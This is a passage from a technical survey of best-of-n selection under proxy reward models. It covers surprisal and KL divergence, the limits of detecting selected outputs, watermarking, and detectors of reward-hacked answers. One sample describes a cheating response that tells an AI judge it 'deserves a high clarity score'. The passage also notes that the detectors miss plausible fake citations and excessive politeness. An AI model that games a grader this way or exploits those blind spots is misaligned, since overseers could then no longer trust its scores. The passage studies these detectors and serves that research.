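An output that passes the test can still be unusual in other ways. Surprisal depends on the exact string, and Jinnai and colleagues point out that "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." count as completely different outputs. They also represented each answer by an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, and measured its distance from the center of all 128 answers to the prompt. The correlation between this distance and log probability was only 0.04 to 0.10. An answer can therefore have average surprisal but differ greatly in meaning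 from the others, and a detector trained on many features of the text may find differences that don't show up in surprisal.

### KL divergence is not extra surprisal

A KL divergence of 3.6 nats does not mean that selected outputs are 3.6 nats more surprising than base samples. The mean surprisal of base samples is the base model's entropy, H(p). For selected outputs, we can split each surprisal into two parts:

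−log p(y) = log(q(y)/p(y)) − log q(y).

Averaged over selected outputs, the first part is the KL divergence and the second is the entropy of the selected distribution, H(q). Subtracting the base model's mean surprisal gives

mean extra surprisal = KL(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p).

The entropy terms can easily outweigh the KL. Suppose a base model gives a plain answer half the time, choosing among e^100 equally likely texts, and an elaborate answer the other half, choosing among e^150. Its mean surprisal is 125.7 nats. If a pass/fail proxy passes only elaborate answers, best-of-n at large n will almost always return a random elaborate answer, with a surprisal of 150.7 nats. The KL is log 2, or 0.7 nats, but the surprisal is 25 nats above the base model's mean. If the proxy passes only plain answers, the KL is the same, but the surprisal is 25 nats below the mean.

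When the score is a hash of the text, the extra surprisal is zero, so the entropy falls by as much as the KL rises.

For best-of-n, the KL term is always below log n, which is 6.9 nats at n = 1,000. Mean surprisal can rise by more than that only if the selected outputs have higher entropy than base samples, which usually means that they are longer or more freely worded. Rarity alone adds little surprisal. Suppose an exploit starts with a move that the base model makes in one out of 1,000 answers, and the rest reads like any other answer. The move adds at most about 6.9 nats more than an ordinary one would. If the surprisal of base samples is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 25 nats, about 39% of them are more surprising than an average answer with this exploit. Surprisal is therefore a poor way to detect the kind of rare exploit that best-of-n can realistically find.

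### How far selection shifts surprisal

How much surprisal changes depends on its relationship with the proxy score. The simplest case assumes that the two are jointly normal under the base model, so that a scatter plot of them forms a tilted oval cloud. Let r be their correlation, and measure both in standard deviations from their means. Surprisal is then r times the score plus noise that is independent of the score. Selection acts only on the score, so the noise still averages zero, and

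mean shift in surprisal = r × (expected maximum of n standard normals),

again in standard deviations. The following table uses r = 0.3 and a standard deviation of 25 nats, which is what 200 tokens would produce if their surprisals varied independently with a standard deviation of about 1.8 nats each.

| n | Expected maximum | Shift in standard deviations | Shift in nats | Base samples above the new mean |
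|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 8 | 38% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 12 | 32% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 19 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 24 | 17% |

Even at n = 1,000, one in six base samples has a higher surprisal than the average selected output. The shift is still large enough to detect over many prompts. About 24% of selected outputs would exceed the surprisal threshold that only 5% of base samples exceed.

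The few measured correlations between reward and surprisal are smaller than 0.3. Ichihara and colleagues correlated base-model probability with scores from Eurus-RM-7B, the reward model they used to measure true quality. With the signs reversed to give correlations with surprisal, their results are 0.22 on AlpacaFarm (general instructions), 0.10 on prompts that test helpfulness and −0.09 on prompts that test harmlessness. If the formula applied, selecting the best of 128 outputs with Eurus-RM-7B would shift surprisal by about 0.6, 0.25 and −0.2 standard deviations, respectively. A weaker reward model could have quite different correlations, especially if it gives long answers higher scores.

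The bigger problem is that a single correlation describes all the outputs together, while best-of-n returns those with the highest scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) plotted 8,192 scores for each of four prompts against a normal distribution and found clear departures, particularly in the tails.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a more general rule, which it applies to undesirable behaviors such as flattering the user. Best-of-n makes a behavior more common if the behavior correlates positively with u^(n−1), where u is the score rank. By the same reasoning, if no scores tie, the mean extra surprisal is exactly the covariance between surprisal and the weight n·u^(n−1), whatever the distributions. At large n, this weight is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring outputs.

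Suppose the score is normally distributed and surprisal is unrelated to it for 99.9% of base samples, with the same 25-nat spread, but the top-scoring 0.1% are strange texts with 200 nats more than the rest. The overall correlation is only about 0.03, so the normal formula predicts a shift of about 2 nats at n = 1,000. But best-of-1,000 returns one of the strange texts 63% of the time, so the true shift is about 126 nats. A correlation measured on a few dozen samples will almost certainly miss this kind of failure, where a proxy is accurate on ordinary text but badly wrong on a small class of bizarre text.

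### Adding likelihood to the score

If winners were bad because they were improbable, it should help to penalize improbable candidates. Jinnai and colleagues tested this by selecting the candidate with the highest

proxy score + β × log probability under the base model.

With β = 0 this is plain best-of-n, and with a very large β it returns the most probable candidate. The paper calls it a KL penalty because the KL divergence between a process that always returns one output and the base model is that output's surprisal. The paper reports at most a marginal improvement, and usually none.

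Ichihara and colleagues repeated the test with five proxy reward models on three sets of prompts, using Eurus-RM-7B to judge which method gave the better answer. They also tested two alternatives, one that penalizes short answers and one, proposed by Jinnai and colleagues, that rewards candidates whose embeddings resemble those of the other candidates.

| Added to the proxy score | Win rate against plain best-of-128 |
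|---|---|
| Log probability | 13.9% to 50.0% |
| Similarity to the other candidates | 49.0% to 62.2% |
| Penalty for short answers | 49.9% to 54.8% |

The log-probability version never beat plain best-of-n. Tuning selected the smallest available β in all 15 cases, which suggests that an even weaker penalty would have been better. A randomized version, which weights candidates by their probability as well as their score, did worse still. With several proxies, it lost to plain best-of-n more often than a single random sample did. The candidates already come from the base model in proportion to their probability, so the weighting effectively counts probability twice, much like the sharpening that produces repetitive text.

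Ichihara and colleagues blame the weak relationship between probability and reward, and probability's bias toward short answers. Penalizing short answers, which counteracts that bias, did slightly better than plain best-of-n in most cases. Using similarity in meaning helped most where the proxy reward model was worst. Its best result, 62.2%, came with a reward model whose scores had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with the judge's.

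These results are indirect evidence against the idea that best-of-n fails mainly by choosing improbable strings, at least for these proxies at n = 128. A penalty can also fail because it promotes short, dull answers, even if some of the worst selected outputs are improbable. And the final judge was another reward model, which has its own errors.

### How to measure it directly

Published measurements of the winner's surprisal as n grows are hard to find, although the experiment is cheap. As *Whether or Where?* points out, one pool of samples gives the expected quality of best-of-n at every n up to the pool size. The same is true of surprisal. Sort a pool of N outputs by proxy score. The output in place i from the bottom wins a random subset of size n with probability

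(i−1 choose n−1) / (N choose n).

The winner's mean surprisal is the average surprisal over the pool with these weights. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used a subset-averaging estimator on 8,192 responses per prompt to track proxy and gold scores, with small reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Adding surprisal to such a study would require only the log probability of each stored response, and would show whether winners become more surprising as the proxy gets worse.

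The estimate is noisy when n is a large part of the pool. With n = 1,000 and N = 8,192, the eight highest-scoring outputs carry about 65% of the weight, so a study would need hundreds of prompts. The study should report the fraction of selected outputs in each tail of the base model's surprisal as well as the mean, because unusually probable and unusually improbable outputs can cancel out in the mean. A random score is a useful control, since surprisal should then stay flat as n increases.

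To learn about exploits, the study would also need a trustworthy measure of quality. It could then compare bad winners with good winners that have similar proxy scores and lengths. If both had the same surprisal, likelihood would not help tell them apart, even if both were more surprising than ordinary samples.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

The closest direct measurements come from models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics and rewarded for correct final answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) took two problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and generated 16 responses to each with Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 16 with a version trained by reinforcement learning. They computed the perplexity of every response under the base model, and the trained model's responses fell in the lower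 part of the base model's range. By this measure, the trained model's text was unusually probable under the base model, although two problems are very little evidence.

By the entropy identity, this can happen even though training increases the KL divergence, because the trained model's outputs are less varied and the fall in entropy can exceed the KL divergence. On another set of competition problems, Yue and colleagues report an entropy of 0.22 for the trained model and about 0.47 for the base model at the same temperature.

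In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) tracked perplexity during training. Responses from successive versions of the model became increasingly probable under the base model, whether or not they were correct. Meanwhile, the base model's responses became less probable under the trained model. The researchers attribute this to the model learning from its own samples. Unlikely responses are rarely sampled and produce only small updates when they are, so training tends to reinforce responses that were already likely. On one benchmark, the model gradually switched from solving problems with code to solving them in ordinary language, even though code had initially been more accurate.

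Best-of-n has no such feedback, since it multiplies the probabilities of answers with the same score by the same factor, however probable they are under the base model. So the drift toward probable text in these experiments is no reason to expect best-of-n winners to be unusually probable.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues show that a trained model can stay close to its base model in most word choices and still be easy to recognize. Qwen3-4B-Base and its trained version differed in their most probable next token at about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's choice at those positions and sampling from the base model everywhere else recovered 90.5% of the trained model's improvement in accuracy on 120 AIME problems. All 1,920 responses generated this way began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, while the base model's own responses opened in many different ways.

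The 4% figure doesn't measure improbability, because two models can disagree on the most likely token when both give the same two tokens almost equal probability. Total surprisal also depends on length. The trained model's responses averaged 6,504 tokens and the base model's 3,248, so at the same perplexity the trained model's responses would have about twice the total surprisal. The same response could therefore look ordinary by perplexity and extreme by total surprisal.

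None of these experiments used a badly flawed proxy. A correctness check can reward a lucky guess, but this seems to have been uncommon. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 of the hardest school-level problems that the trained model had answered correctly, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 23 of them. A reward model that overrates qualities such as false confidence or odd formatting could raise or lower surprisal, and these results don't show which.

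They are also of little use for estimating how often best-of-n would find a rare exploit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that this depends on the exploit's probability under the base model and on the number of draws. Reinforcement learning could find such an exploit once during a long run and then make it common.

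## Telling selected outputs from ordinary samples

A detector could combine surprisal with any number of other properties of a text. To see how well any detector could do, suppose a coin flip decides whether we see the output selected by best-of-n or a single random sample from the base model. We know the prompt, the base model and n, and have to guess which one we were shown.

### The best possible test

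A guesser can mistake an ordinary sample for a selected one, which is a false alarm, or miss a selected output. The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the test that catches the most selected outputs for a given rate of false alarms. This test divides each output's probability under best-of-n by its probability under the base model, and flags the output if the ratio is above a cutoff. For best-of-n the ratio is n·u^(n−1), which depends only on the score rank u and rises with it, so the best test flags every output that ranks above some threshold t. Once we know an output's rank, reading its text doesn't help us tell whether it was selected, because outputs with the same rank have the same ratio.

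An ordinary sample ranks above t with probability 1 − t, and a winner with probability 1 − t^n. The difference between these rates, t − t^n, is the test's advantage. It is largest at the rank where the ratio equals 1, which is t = n^(−1/(n−1)), and its value there is

n^(−1/(n−1)) · (n−1)/n.

Statisticians call this maximum the total variation distance between the two processes. It is 0 if the best guesser does no better than chance and 1 if the best guesser is always right.

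| n | Threshold rank | False alarms | Missed winners | Advantage | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.630 | 37% | 16% | 0.47 | 74% |
| 10 | 0.774 | 23% | 8% | 0.70 | 85% |
| 100 | 0.955 | 4.5% | 1.0% | 0.945 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.992 | 99.6% |

Mroueh (2024) gives the same expression as an upper bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. As with KL divergence, ties in the score can only lower the true value. If the proxy is a pass/fail check that half of the base model's outputs pass, the advantage never exceeds 0.5, so the best guesser is right at most 75% of the time.

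Anyone who has the proxy and a pool of base samples for the same prompt can therefore almost always recognize a winner at n = 100. The pool is necessary because a raw score of 2.6 means little until we know what other answers scored. A few hundred samples are enough at n = 100. With only 20, on average one would rank above the threshold.

These figures assume that winners and ordinary samples are equally common. If only one text in 1,000 comes from best-of-100, about 98% of the texts the test flags are false alarms. Even an output at the top of the ranking has only a 9% chance of being a winner, because the likelihood ratio cannot exceed n, which is 100 here.

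### Guessing without the proxy

Someone without the proxy can use only features related to the score. Their best method is to average the factor n·u^(n−1) over all base outputs that share the features they can see, and guess "selected" when the average is above 1.

Suppose that about 10% of the base model's answers to a prompt contain a worked example, but 30% of the top 5% by proxy score do. Best-of-100 returns an answer from that top 5% more than 99% of the time, so about 30% of selected answers contain a worked example. Someone who guesses "selected" whenever they see one has an advantage of 0.20 and is right 60% of the time. If they could see the proxy scores, they would be right 97% of the time.

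The advantage falls to zero if no visible feature is related to the score, as when the score is a hash of the text. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2024) uses this fact to mark text invisibly. The method draws several candidate continuations and hashes each short run of tokens, typically four or five, with a secret key. It combines the resulting pseudorandom numbers into a score for each candidate, keeps the highest-scoring one, and repeats the process until the text is complete. Anyone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether they are suspiciously high. Bahri and Wieting prove that, without the key, the output has the same distribution as ordinary sampling. The proof assumes that the hashed values behave independently, which can fail if the same phrases tend to occur together.

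This guarantee assumes a random key and covers only one output at a time. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) notes that such schemes need careful key management to keep outputs diverse over many generations. Suppose a model has 1,000 equally likely answers to a short question. Under a fixed key, the same answer always has the highest score, so best-of-100 returns it 9.5% of the time instead of 0.1%. Nobody could detect this from a single answer, but anyone who asked the question 100 times would notice the repetition.

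*Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) applies the same idea to images and gives images with similar content the same secret score. Candidates may then tie, so the method needs a more careful selection rule to keep the overall distribution unchanged.

A reward model's scores usually depend partly on things a reader could see. To measure how much, we can train a classifier to tell winners from ordinary samples, without giving it the proxy scores, and test it on new prompts. If it is right 60% of the time, its advantage is 0.20, and the true visible difference is at least that large. However, with enough examples, the classifier could learn to approximate the reward model itself, and it might succeed by using subtle patterns no human reader would notice.

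### One output and many

Selected outputs are much easier to tell from ordinary samples when there are many to examine instead of one. In the earlier example, where score and surprisal had a correlation of 0.3, the mean surprisal of winners at n = 1,000 was 0.97 standard deviations above that of base samples. For a single output, the best cutoff is halfway between the two means, but the distributions overlap so much that even this cutoff gives the right answer only about 69% of the time.

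Suppose we have 20 answers to different prompts, either all winners or all ordinary samples. We measure each answer's surprisal in standard deviations from the base model's mean for that prompt, then average the 20 results. Averaging leaves the shift at 0.97 but divides the random variation by √20, from 1 to about 0.22. The means are then more than four standard errors apart, and a guesser who uses the halfway cutoff is right about 98.5% of the time. A cutoff that gives false alarms in 5% of groups of ordinary samples would catch over 99% of groups of winners.

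The number of answers needed scales with the inverse square of the shift. At n = 4, the same correlation gives a shift of only 0.31 standard deviations, so reaching the same accuracy takes about 200 answers.

KL divergence also shows how little of the selection is visible in surprisal. For two normal distributions with the same spread, the divergence is half the squared shift in standard deviations, which here is about 0.47 nats. That is about 8% of the total divergence for best-of-1,000, which is 5.9 nats. KL adds up over independent outputs, so 20 answers provide about 9.4 nats of evidence from surprisal alone.

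The watermark becomes easier to detect in longer texts for the same reason. Bahri and Wieting give a lower bound on the AUROC, the probability that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the detector is useless, and 1 means it is perfect. In the simplest version of the method, which chooses among single tokens instead of longer continuations, the bound rises from 0.65 for a text of 20 tokens to 0.90 for one of 100, given ten draws per step and an average entropy of 1 nat.

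Pooling only works if selection affected most of the group. If one of the 20 answers is a winner, the average shifts by about 0.05 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from noise. Even when every answer is a winner, we can't tell from the average which ones are exploits. A company could use pooling to detect that a supplier had applied best-of-n to its answers, but pooling wouldn't help a user with one suspicious answer.

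### Caution: using prediction error to find atypical candidates

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block try to flag individual candidates as atypical during best-of-n selection. Their method, caution, reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning idea that rewards a system for visiting situations it predicts badly. Caution penalizes candidates that a small network predicts badly.

The method works as follows:

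1. Generate ordinary responses from the base model to a set of training prompts. The responses need no labels for quality or correctness.
2. Run each response through the first layers of the reward model and record the resulting features, a list of numbers that the later layers use to compute the score.
3. Train a separate network, the predictor, to produce the same features from the same text.
4. During best-of-n, compute the squared distance between the predicted and actual features of each candidate. A large error suggests that the candidate is unlike the training responses.
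5. Put the errors and the reward scores on a common scale, subtract a weighted error from each score, and choose the candidate with the highest result.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model, with up to 512 samples per prompt. The researchers trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K problems, then tested it on new GSM8K problems, harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a broad set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the accuracy at n = 512, followed by the best accuracy at any n.

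| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Low prediction error only | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |
| Both | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |

When candidates were selected by reward alone, accuracy fell sharply at large n. Caution prevented most of this drop on GSM8K, and choosing the most predictable candidate while ignoring the reward did almost as well. On the other two benchmarks, using the reward as well as predictability gave worse results than using predictability alone.

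Accuracy depended on the choice of features. When the researchers replaced the reward model's features with those of a randomly initialized network, the best accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution at the same weight and 71.2% for reward alone in that test. The random version never exceeded the peak accuracy of reward alone. So a response may look atypical in one set of features but ordinary in another.

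Predictors with the reward model's full architecture had about half the prediction error of simpler ones, but their final accuracy was slightly lower, at 78% to 80% compared with 81% to 82%. The researchers' explanation is that a very good predictor also reproduces the features of atypical responses, so its error no longer distinguishes them from ordinary ones.

### A fluent wrong answer with the top score

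One of the paper's examples shows what caution may be detecting. In the problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The question is how much Raymond's and David's amounts differ. Raymond does 200 pounds and David does 100, so the correct answer is 100 pounds.

The response sets out numbered steps and correctly finds that David does 100 pounds. It also states that Raymond does half as much as Sarah, but then halves David's amount instead of Sarah's and gets a difference of 50. The solution would look clear and thorough to anyone skimming it. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000, but the penalty for prediction error moved it down to 996th.

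The response also left out the marker of four # signs that the prompt required before the final number, so its high error may not reflect the mistake. *From Curiosity to Caution* gives the missing format as the likely cause. In a second example, which shows the reverse, a short, correct solution about rodents in a pet shop included the marker and ranked 976th by reward but first after the penalty.

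The appendix has two more pairs of responses. In one problem, a borrower owes $100 at 2% interest a month for three months. The high-scoring response treats the rate as annual, makes an arithmetic error, and gives $105 instead of $106. In the other, the high-scoring response counts two-day totals of birds twice and gets an average of 64.29 a day instead of 40. Both high-scoring responses omit the marker, and the correct alternatives include it. A program that checked only for the marker would have sorted all of these examples correctly.

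The paper suggests that format contributed to the gains. It notes that on easier problems, most responses contain the correct answer but some ignore the required format, and that selecting for low prediction error at least filters those out. Format also seems to have affected the BigBench-Hard result. Many of the questions are multiple-choice, so random guessing should do much better than 1.7%, which suggests that many of the selected responses did not give their answer in a form the grader could read.

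Some selected outputs still differ measurably from ordinary samples in format, but these results are weak evidence that caution can detect false reasoning in a properly formatted answer.

### What "out of distribution" can mean

The paper describes the responses that caution penalizes as "out of distribution". This can't be literally true in best-of-n, because every candidate is a sample from the base model. The phrase could mean that a response is rare under the base model, that it is unlike the data used to train the reward model, or that the reward model misjudges it. A response can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. For example, a reward model can misjudge responses much like those in its training data.

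To describe where the reward model errs, the theory in *From Curiosity to Caution* represents each response as a point in a space with many dimensions. True quality depends on only a few of these dimensions, and the reward model adds errors that depend on the rest. The base model's samples vary in every dimension, so the outputs that the reward model overrates are well within what the base model can write.

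In this simplified model, quality never falls as n grows. If errors and quality vary equally, best-of-n achieves about 71% of the quality that a perfect proxy would, at every n. The theory therefore explains why plain best-of-n falls short of the best candidate, but not why accuracy falls in the experiments. In the theory, caution keeps the expected shortfall below a fixed limit, while the shortfall of plain best-of-n keeps growing with n.

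The proof also assumes that the predictor learns only from responses in the region where the proxy is accurate. In the experiments, it learned from ordinary base-model responses, which may include the exploits. If the base model often makes an error that the reward model overlooks, the predictor will learn to reproduce the features of responses with that error, and the penalty will be small. The tidy but wrong answer about the speed of blue light would probably get a small penalty, because its layout and tone are ordinary. So caution should work best against exploits that the base model rarely produces, and worst against those that best-of-n finds even at small n.

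### InfoRM and outliers after reinforcement learning

Another way to look for atypical outputs is to change the reward model so that they stand out. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) extend InfoRM, a reward model from their earlier conference paper. InfoRM compresses each response into features that keep information about which answer people prefer and discard as much else as possible.

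The researchers compared responses from before and after reinforcement learning. They computed the mean and covariance of the earlier responses' features, then measured each later response's Mahalanobis distance from that mean. This distance accounts for how much the features normally vary in each direction. For example, suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A response that is 5 units from the mean on only the first feature has a distance of 5, while one that is 5 units away on only the second has a distance of 0.5.

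If the features are normally distributed, the squared distance follows a known distribution, so each response gets a p-value. The researchers count responses with a p-value below 0.01 as outliers and use their share to monitor training. The share was low at first and rose sharply later.

GPT-4 separately identified reward-hacked responses by looking for excessive caution, irrelevant answers, and wordy or repetitive text. Across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets, the hacked responses were clear outliers, while the trained models' other responses stayed close to the earlier ones. This pattern was not reliable in the features of a standard reward model, where some outliers were not hacked. Of the distance measures compared, only Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the hacked responses, while straight-line distance and the angle between feature vectors did not.

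This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce responses that are both bad and atypical, but weaker evidence about exploits in general, because GPT-4 based its "hacked" labels on faults visible in the text. It might have missed a persuasive answer with an invented fact, so the experiment could not show whether such answers are outliers.

The researchers also discarded the most extreme responses from the earlier model before testing, to make the features closer to normal. That may be reasonable when monitoring training, but best-of-n selects winners from all the base model's samples, including the extreme ones. A fair test would compare winners with fresh samples from the base model, without removing the extreme ones.

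The size of the effect doesn't carry over from reinforcement learning to best-of-n either, because best-of-n can make outliers at most n times as common as they are among base samples, while reinforcement learning has no such limit. Miao and colleagues' distance measure would work equally well on best-of-n winners, though, and would show whether bad winners are farther from the center than good ones with similar scores.

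### A readout that detects absurdity

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, October 2026) is mostly about uncertainty, but an appendix uses the same method to test whether a language model's internal state distinguishes cheating responses (reward hacking) from honest ones. For each word in the vocabulary, the method estimates a direction in the model's internal activity that makes the model more likely to use that word. Comparing an internal state with these directions gives a list of the words that best match that state.

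The researchers took 100 pairs of responses from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset in which one response games a stated metric and the other does the task properly. One task asked for a clear explanation of a complex concept, to be rated by a language model. The cheating response described photosynthesis in dense technical language, then told the judge that it "deserves a high clarity score".

The researchers ran each response through three models, as if each model had just written it. They averaged the difference between cheating and honest responses over 70 pairs and looked up the words that matched the average. These included "ironically", "bizarre" and "absurd" for Gemma 4, "joke" and "fake" for Magistral, and "grotesque" and "supposedly" for Qwen3.5.

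They then built a scale running from common English words to the fifteen best-matching words, and used it to score held-out responses.

| Model | AUROC on the other 30 pairs | AUROC on unseen types of cheating | AUROC of length alone on unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Magistral | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.59 |

The scale worked best on piles of adjectives, strings of jargon, and sentences addressed to the judge. It worked worst on plausible fake citations and excessive politeness. Braun and colleagues conclude that it detects absurdity and pretense rather than an intention to cheat, and that it misses cheats that do not look strange.

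The experiment used responses from a dataset and involved neither best-of-n nor reinforcement learning. Nobody measured how often the three models would have written these responses or how highly a reward model would have scored them. We therefore can't infer from the results what share of winners would look absurd.

They do show that a detector can have a high average accuracy and still miss a particular kind of exploit almost completely. Even with a high average, most of its alarms can be false when exploits are rare. If the readout's scores were normally distributed with equal spread for cheating and honest responses, an AUROC of 0.92 would mean that it could catch about 37% of cheating responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At that threshold, only about 4% of its alarms would be correct if one response in 1,000 were an exploit, compared with about 80% if best-of-n had raised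 that share to 10%.

That calculation assumes that the winners contain the same mix of cheats as the dataset, but best-of-n can only return what the base model writes. Language models invent plausible citations in ordinary use, so a proxy that overrates citations could select such an answer from a handful of candidates. Answers containing self-praise aimed at a judge are probably much rarer unless the prompt mentions a judge. The readout could therefore do much worse on the winners of a small best-of-n round than it did on the dataset.

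## Changes in length, format and style

A short program can count features of a text such as words, bullet points, bold phrases and exclamation marks, without the base model's probabilities or a trained detector. The drift of a feature is its average among selected outputs minus its average among base samples for the same prompts. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the average is the share of answers that have it. If 30% of base samples contain a list and 45% of selected outputs do, the drift is 15 percentage points.

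Drift depends on n, so a study should report it as a curve over n. The pool estimate described for surprisal, which *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies to reward, works equally well for word counts. In the blue-sky example, only the top-scoring of the five answers has bullet points. A random subset of n answers includes it with probability n/5, and it is always selected when included, so the estimated share of bulleted answers is 20% at n = 1, 40% at n = 2 and 100% at n = 5. A real study would need far more than five candidates and one prompt.

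The prompts have to stay the same at every n, because a request for an essay gets a longer answer than a question about a capital city even without selection. The number of prompts also limits precision, since sampling 64 candidates for one prompt gives no information about the outputs for another. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length in models trained with reinforcement learning, found 500 outputs from a fixed set of prompts sufficient for its comparisons. If half of the outputs have a feature, the standard error with 500 independent outputs is about 2.2 percentage points.

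Average length can hide changes in the distribution of lengths. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) plots the full range of lengths that best-of-n selects with several 7-billion-parameter reward models. ODIN, a reward model designed to separate length from quality, selected fewer extremely long answers, but mostly replaced them with medium-length answers rather than short ones.

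### Bold text and lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give the clearest measurements of format drift under best-of-n in *From Lists to Emojis*. Their base model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. They sampled answers at temperature 1 to 805 prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark and about 2,000 from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, then selected among them with four reward models. The first reward model was trained on a version of UltraFeedback that excluded answers with bold text or lists. The other three were trained on the same data plus a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had bold text for one model, a list for another, and either one for the third.

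The added pairs had a large effect on the reward models. In tests on pairs of answers that differed only in format, the first reward model preferred the bold version 57.5% of the time and the list version 51%. A reward model trained on data with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs added preferred them 83% and 80% of the time.

The effect on the selected answers was much smaller. With all four reward models, the shares of answers with bold text and with lists rose as n grew. The following table shows the rise for the reward model with both biases, next to the upper limit 1 − (1−p)^n, where p is the starting share.

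| Feature | Starting share | Share after selection | Limit at n = 2 | Limit at n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 42.8% | 51.9% | 67.3% | 89.3% |
| List | 57.1% | 64.4% | 81.6% | 96.6% |

Both rises are about three standard errors or more, even if they come from the smaller set of prompts, so they are probably not noise. But they are well below the rise that selecting between just two candidates would allow.

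The limit is somewhat too high because it assumes that all prompts have the same base rate. If the model always used bold text for 42.8% of prompts and never for the others, selection could not change the share at any n. Real prompts lie between these extremes, and a request for a one-line answer probably gets almost no lists. The preference for bold text may also be weak. An 83% win rate measures how often bold text raises the score, not by how much, and a small bonus rarely changes the winner when the candidates' scores differ a lot for other reasons.

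Training changed format much more. Zhang and colleagues started from a different model, Llama-3-8B-SFT, which used bold text in only 0.37% of answers. This rose to 22.7% with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and to 26.9% with iterative DPO, which repeatedly trains a model to favor its own high-scoring answers over its low-scoring ones. Best-of-n would need at least 85 candidates to reach 26.9%, even if the proxy ranked every answer with bold text above every answer without it.

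### Why reward models favor long answers

Length is the most studied kind of drift. In the pairs of answers that reward models learn from, the preferred one is usually longer. Zhang and colleagues found that preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160 in 50,000 comparisons from LMSYS-Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots. About 60% of preferred answers were longer than the rejected ones in the data used for *RRM* (2024), a method for training more robust reward models.

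The usual training objective treats the difference between two scores as the log odds that the first answer wins. If longer answers win 60% of comparisons and a reward model's only input is which answer is longer, it would fit the data best by scoring the longer one log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, higher. Length should affect the scores less if the model can also detect good content. But counting words is much easier than checking a proof, so length will tend to have the most influence where quality is hardest to judge.

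Researchers often call the result a spurious correlation, as *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) does. This isn't always fair, because what makes an answer longer, such as an extra example or a step that a shorter answer skips, may also make it better. Raters may also simply like long answers, which the next section discusses.

### A doubling in length and a 7.5% difference

Published estimates of length drift under best-of-n appear to disagree. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulation of training from human feedback, the base model's answers averaged 278 characters and those selected by best-of-16 averaged 570. PPO raised the average to 637, apparently also in characters. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *PiKa* that length is not the main factor in their reward model's choices. They had GPT-4o write five answers to each of 5,000 difficult prompts and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.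 The highest-scoring answers averaged 5,343 characters, 7.5% more than the rejected ones, which averaged 4,969. The longest of the five answers scored highest 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

The method pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, so the 7.5% is the difference between those two. Drift is the difference between the highest-scoring answer and an ordinary sample. If ordinary answers lie halfway between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, the drift at n = 5 is about 3.6%.

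The rule that gave the shift in surprisal also applies to length. The drift is r × s × (expected maximum of n standard normals), where r is now the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt and s is the standard deviation of their lengths. Lengths are only roughly normal, so the results are approximate. The expected maximum is 1.16 for n = 5 and 1.77 for n = 16. Dividing each study's drift by the expected maximum for its n gives estimates of r × s of about 165 characters for *AlpacaFarm* and 161 for *PiKa*.

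With 16 candidates, best-of-n selection would have lengthened the *PiKa* answers by about 284 characters, close to the 292 in *AlpacaFarm*. An increase of this size doubles the length of a short paragraph but adds less than 6% to an answer of 5,000 characters.

Under the same assumptions, the correlation r must be a little under 0.3 for the longest of five answers to win 30.8% of the time. The standard deviation s is then about 560 characters, or 11% of the average length. The percentage drift was therefore small largely because GPT-4o's answers to the same prompt were similar in length. In *AlpacaFarm*, the correlation must have been about 0.6 even if the standard deviation was as large as the average length. Best-of-n can only choose among the lengths the base model produces, so the same reward model may cause large drift with one base model and hardly any with another.

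### Newer reward models

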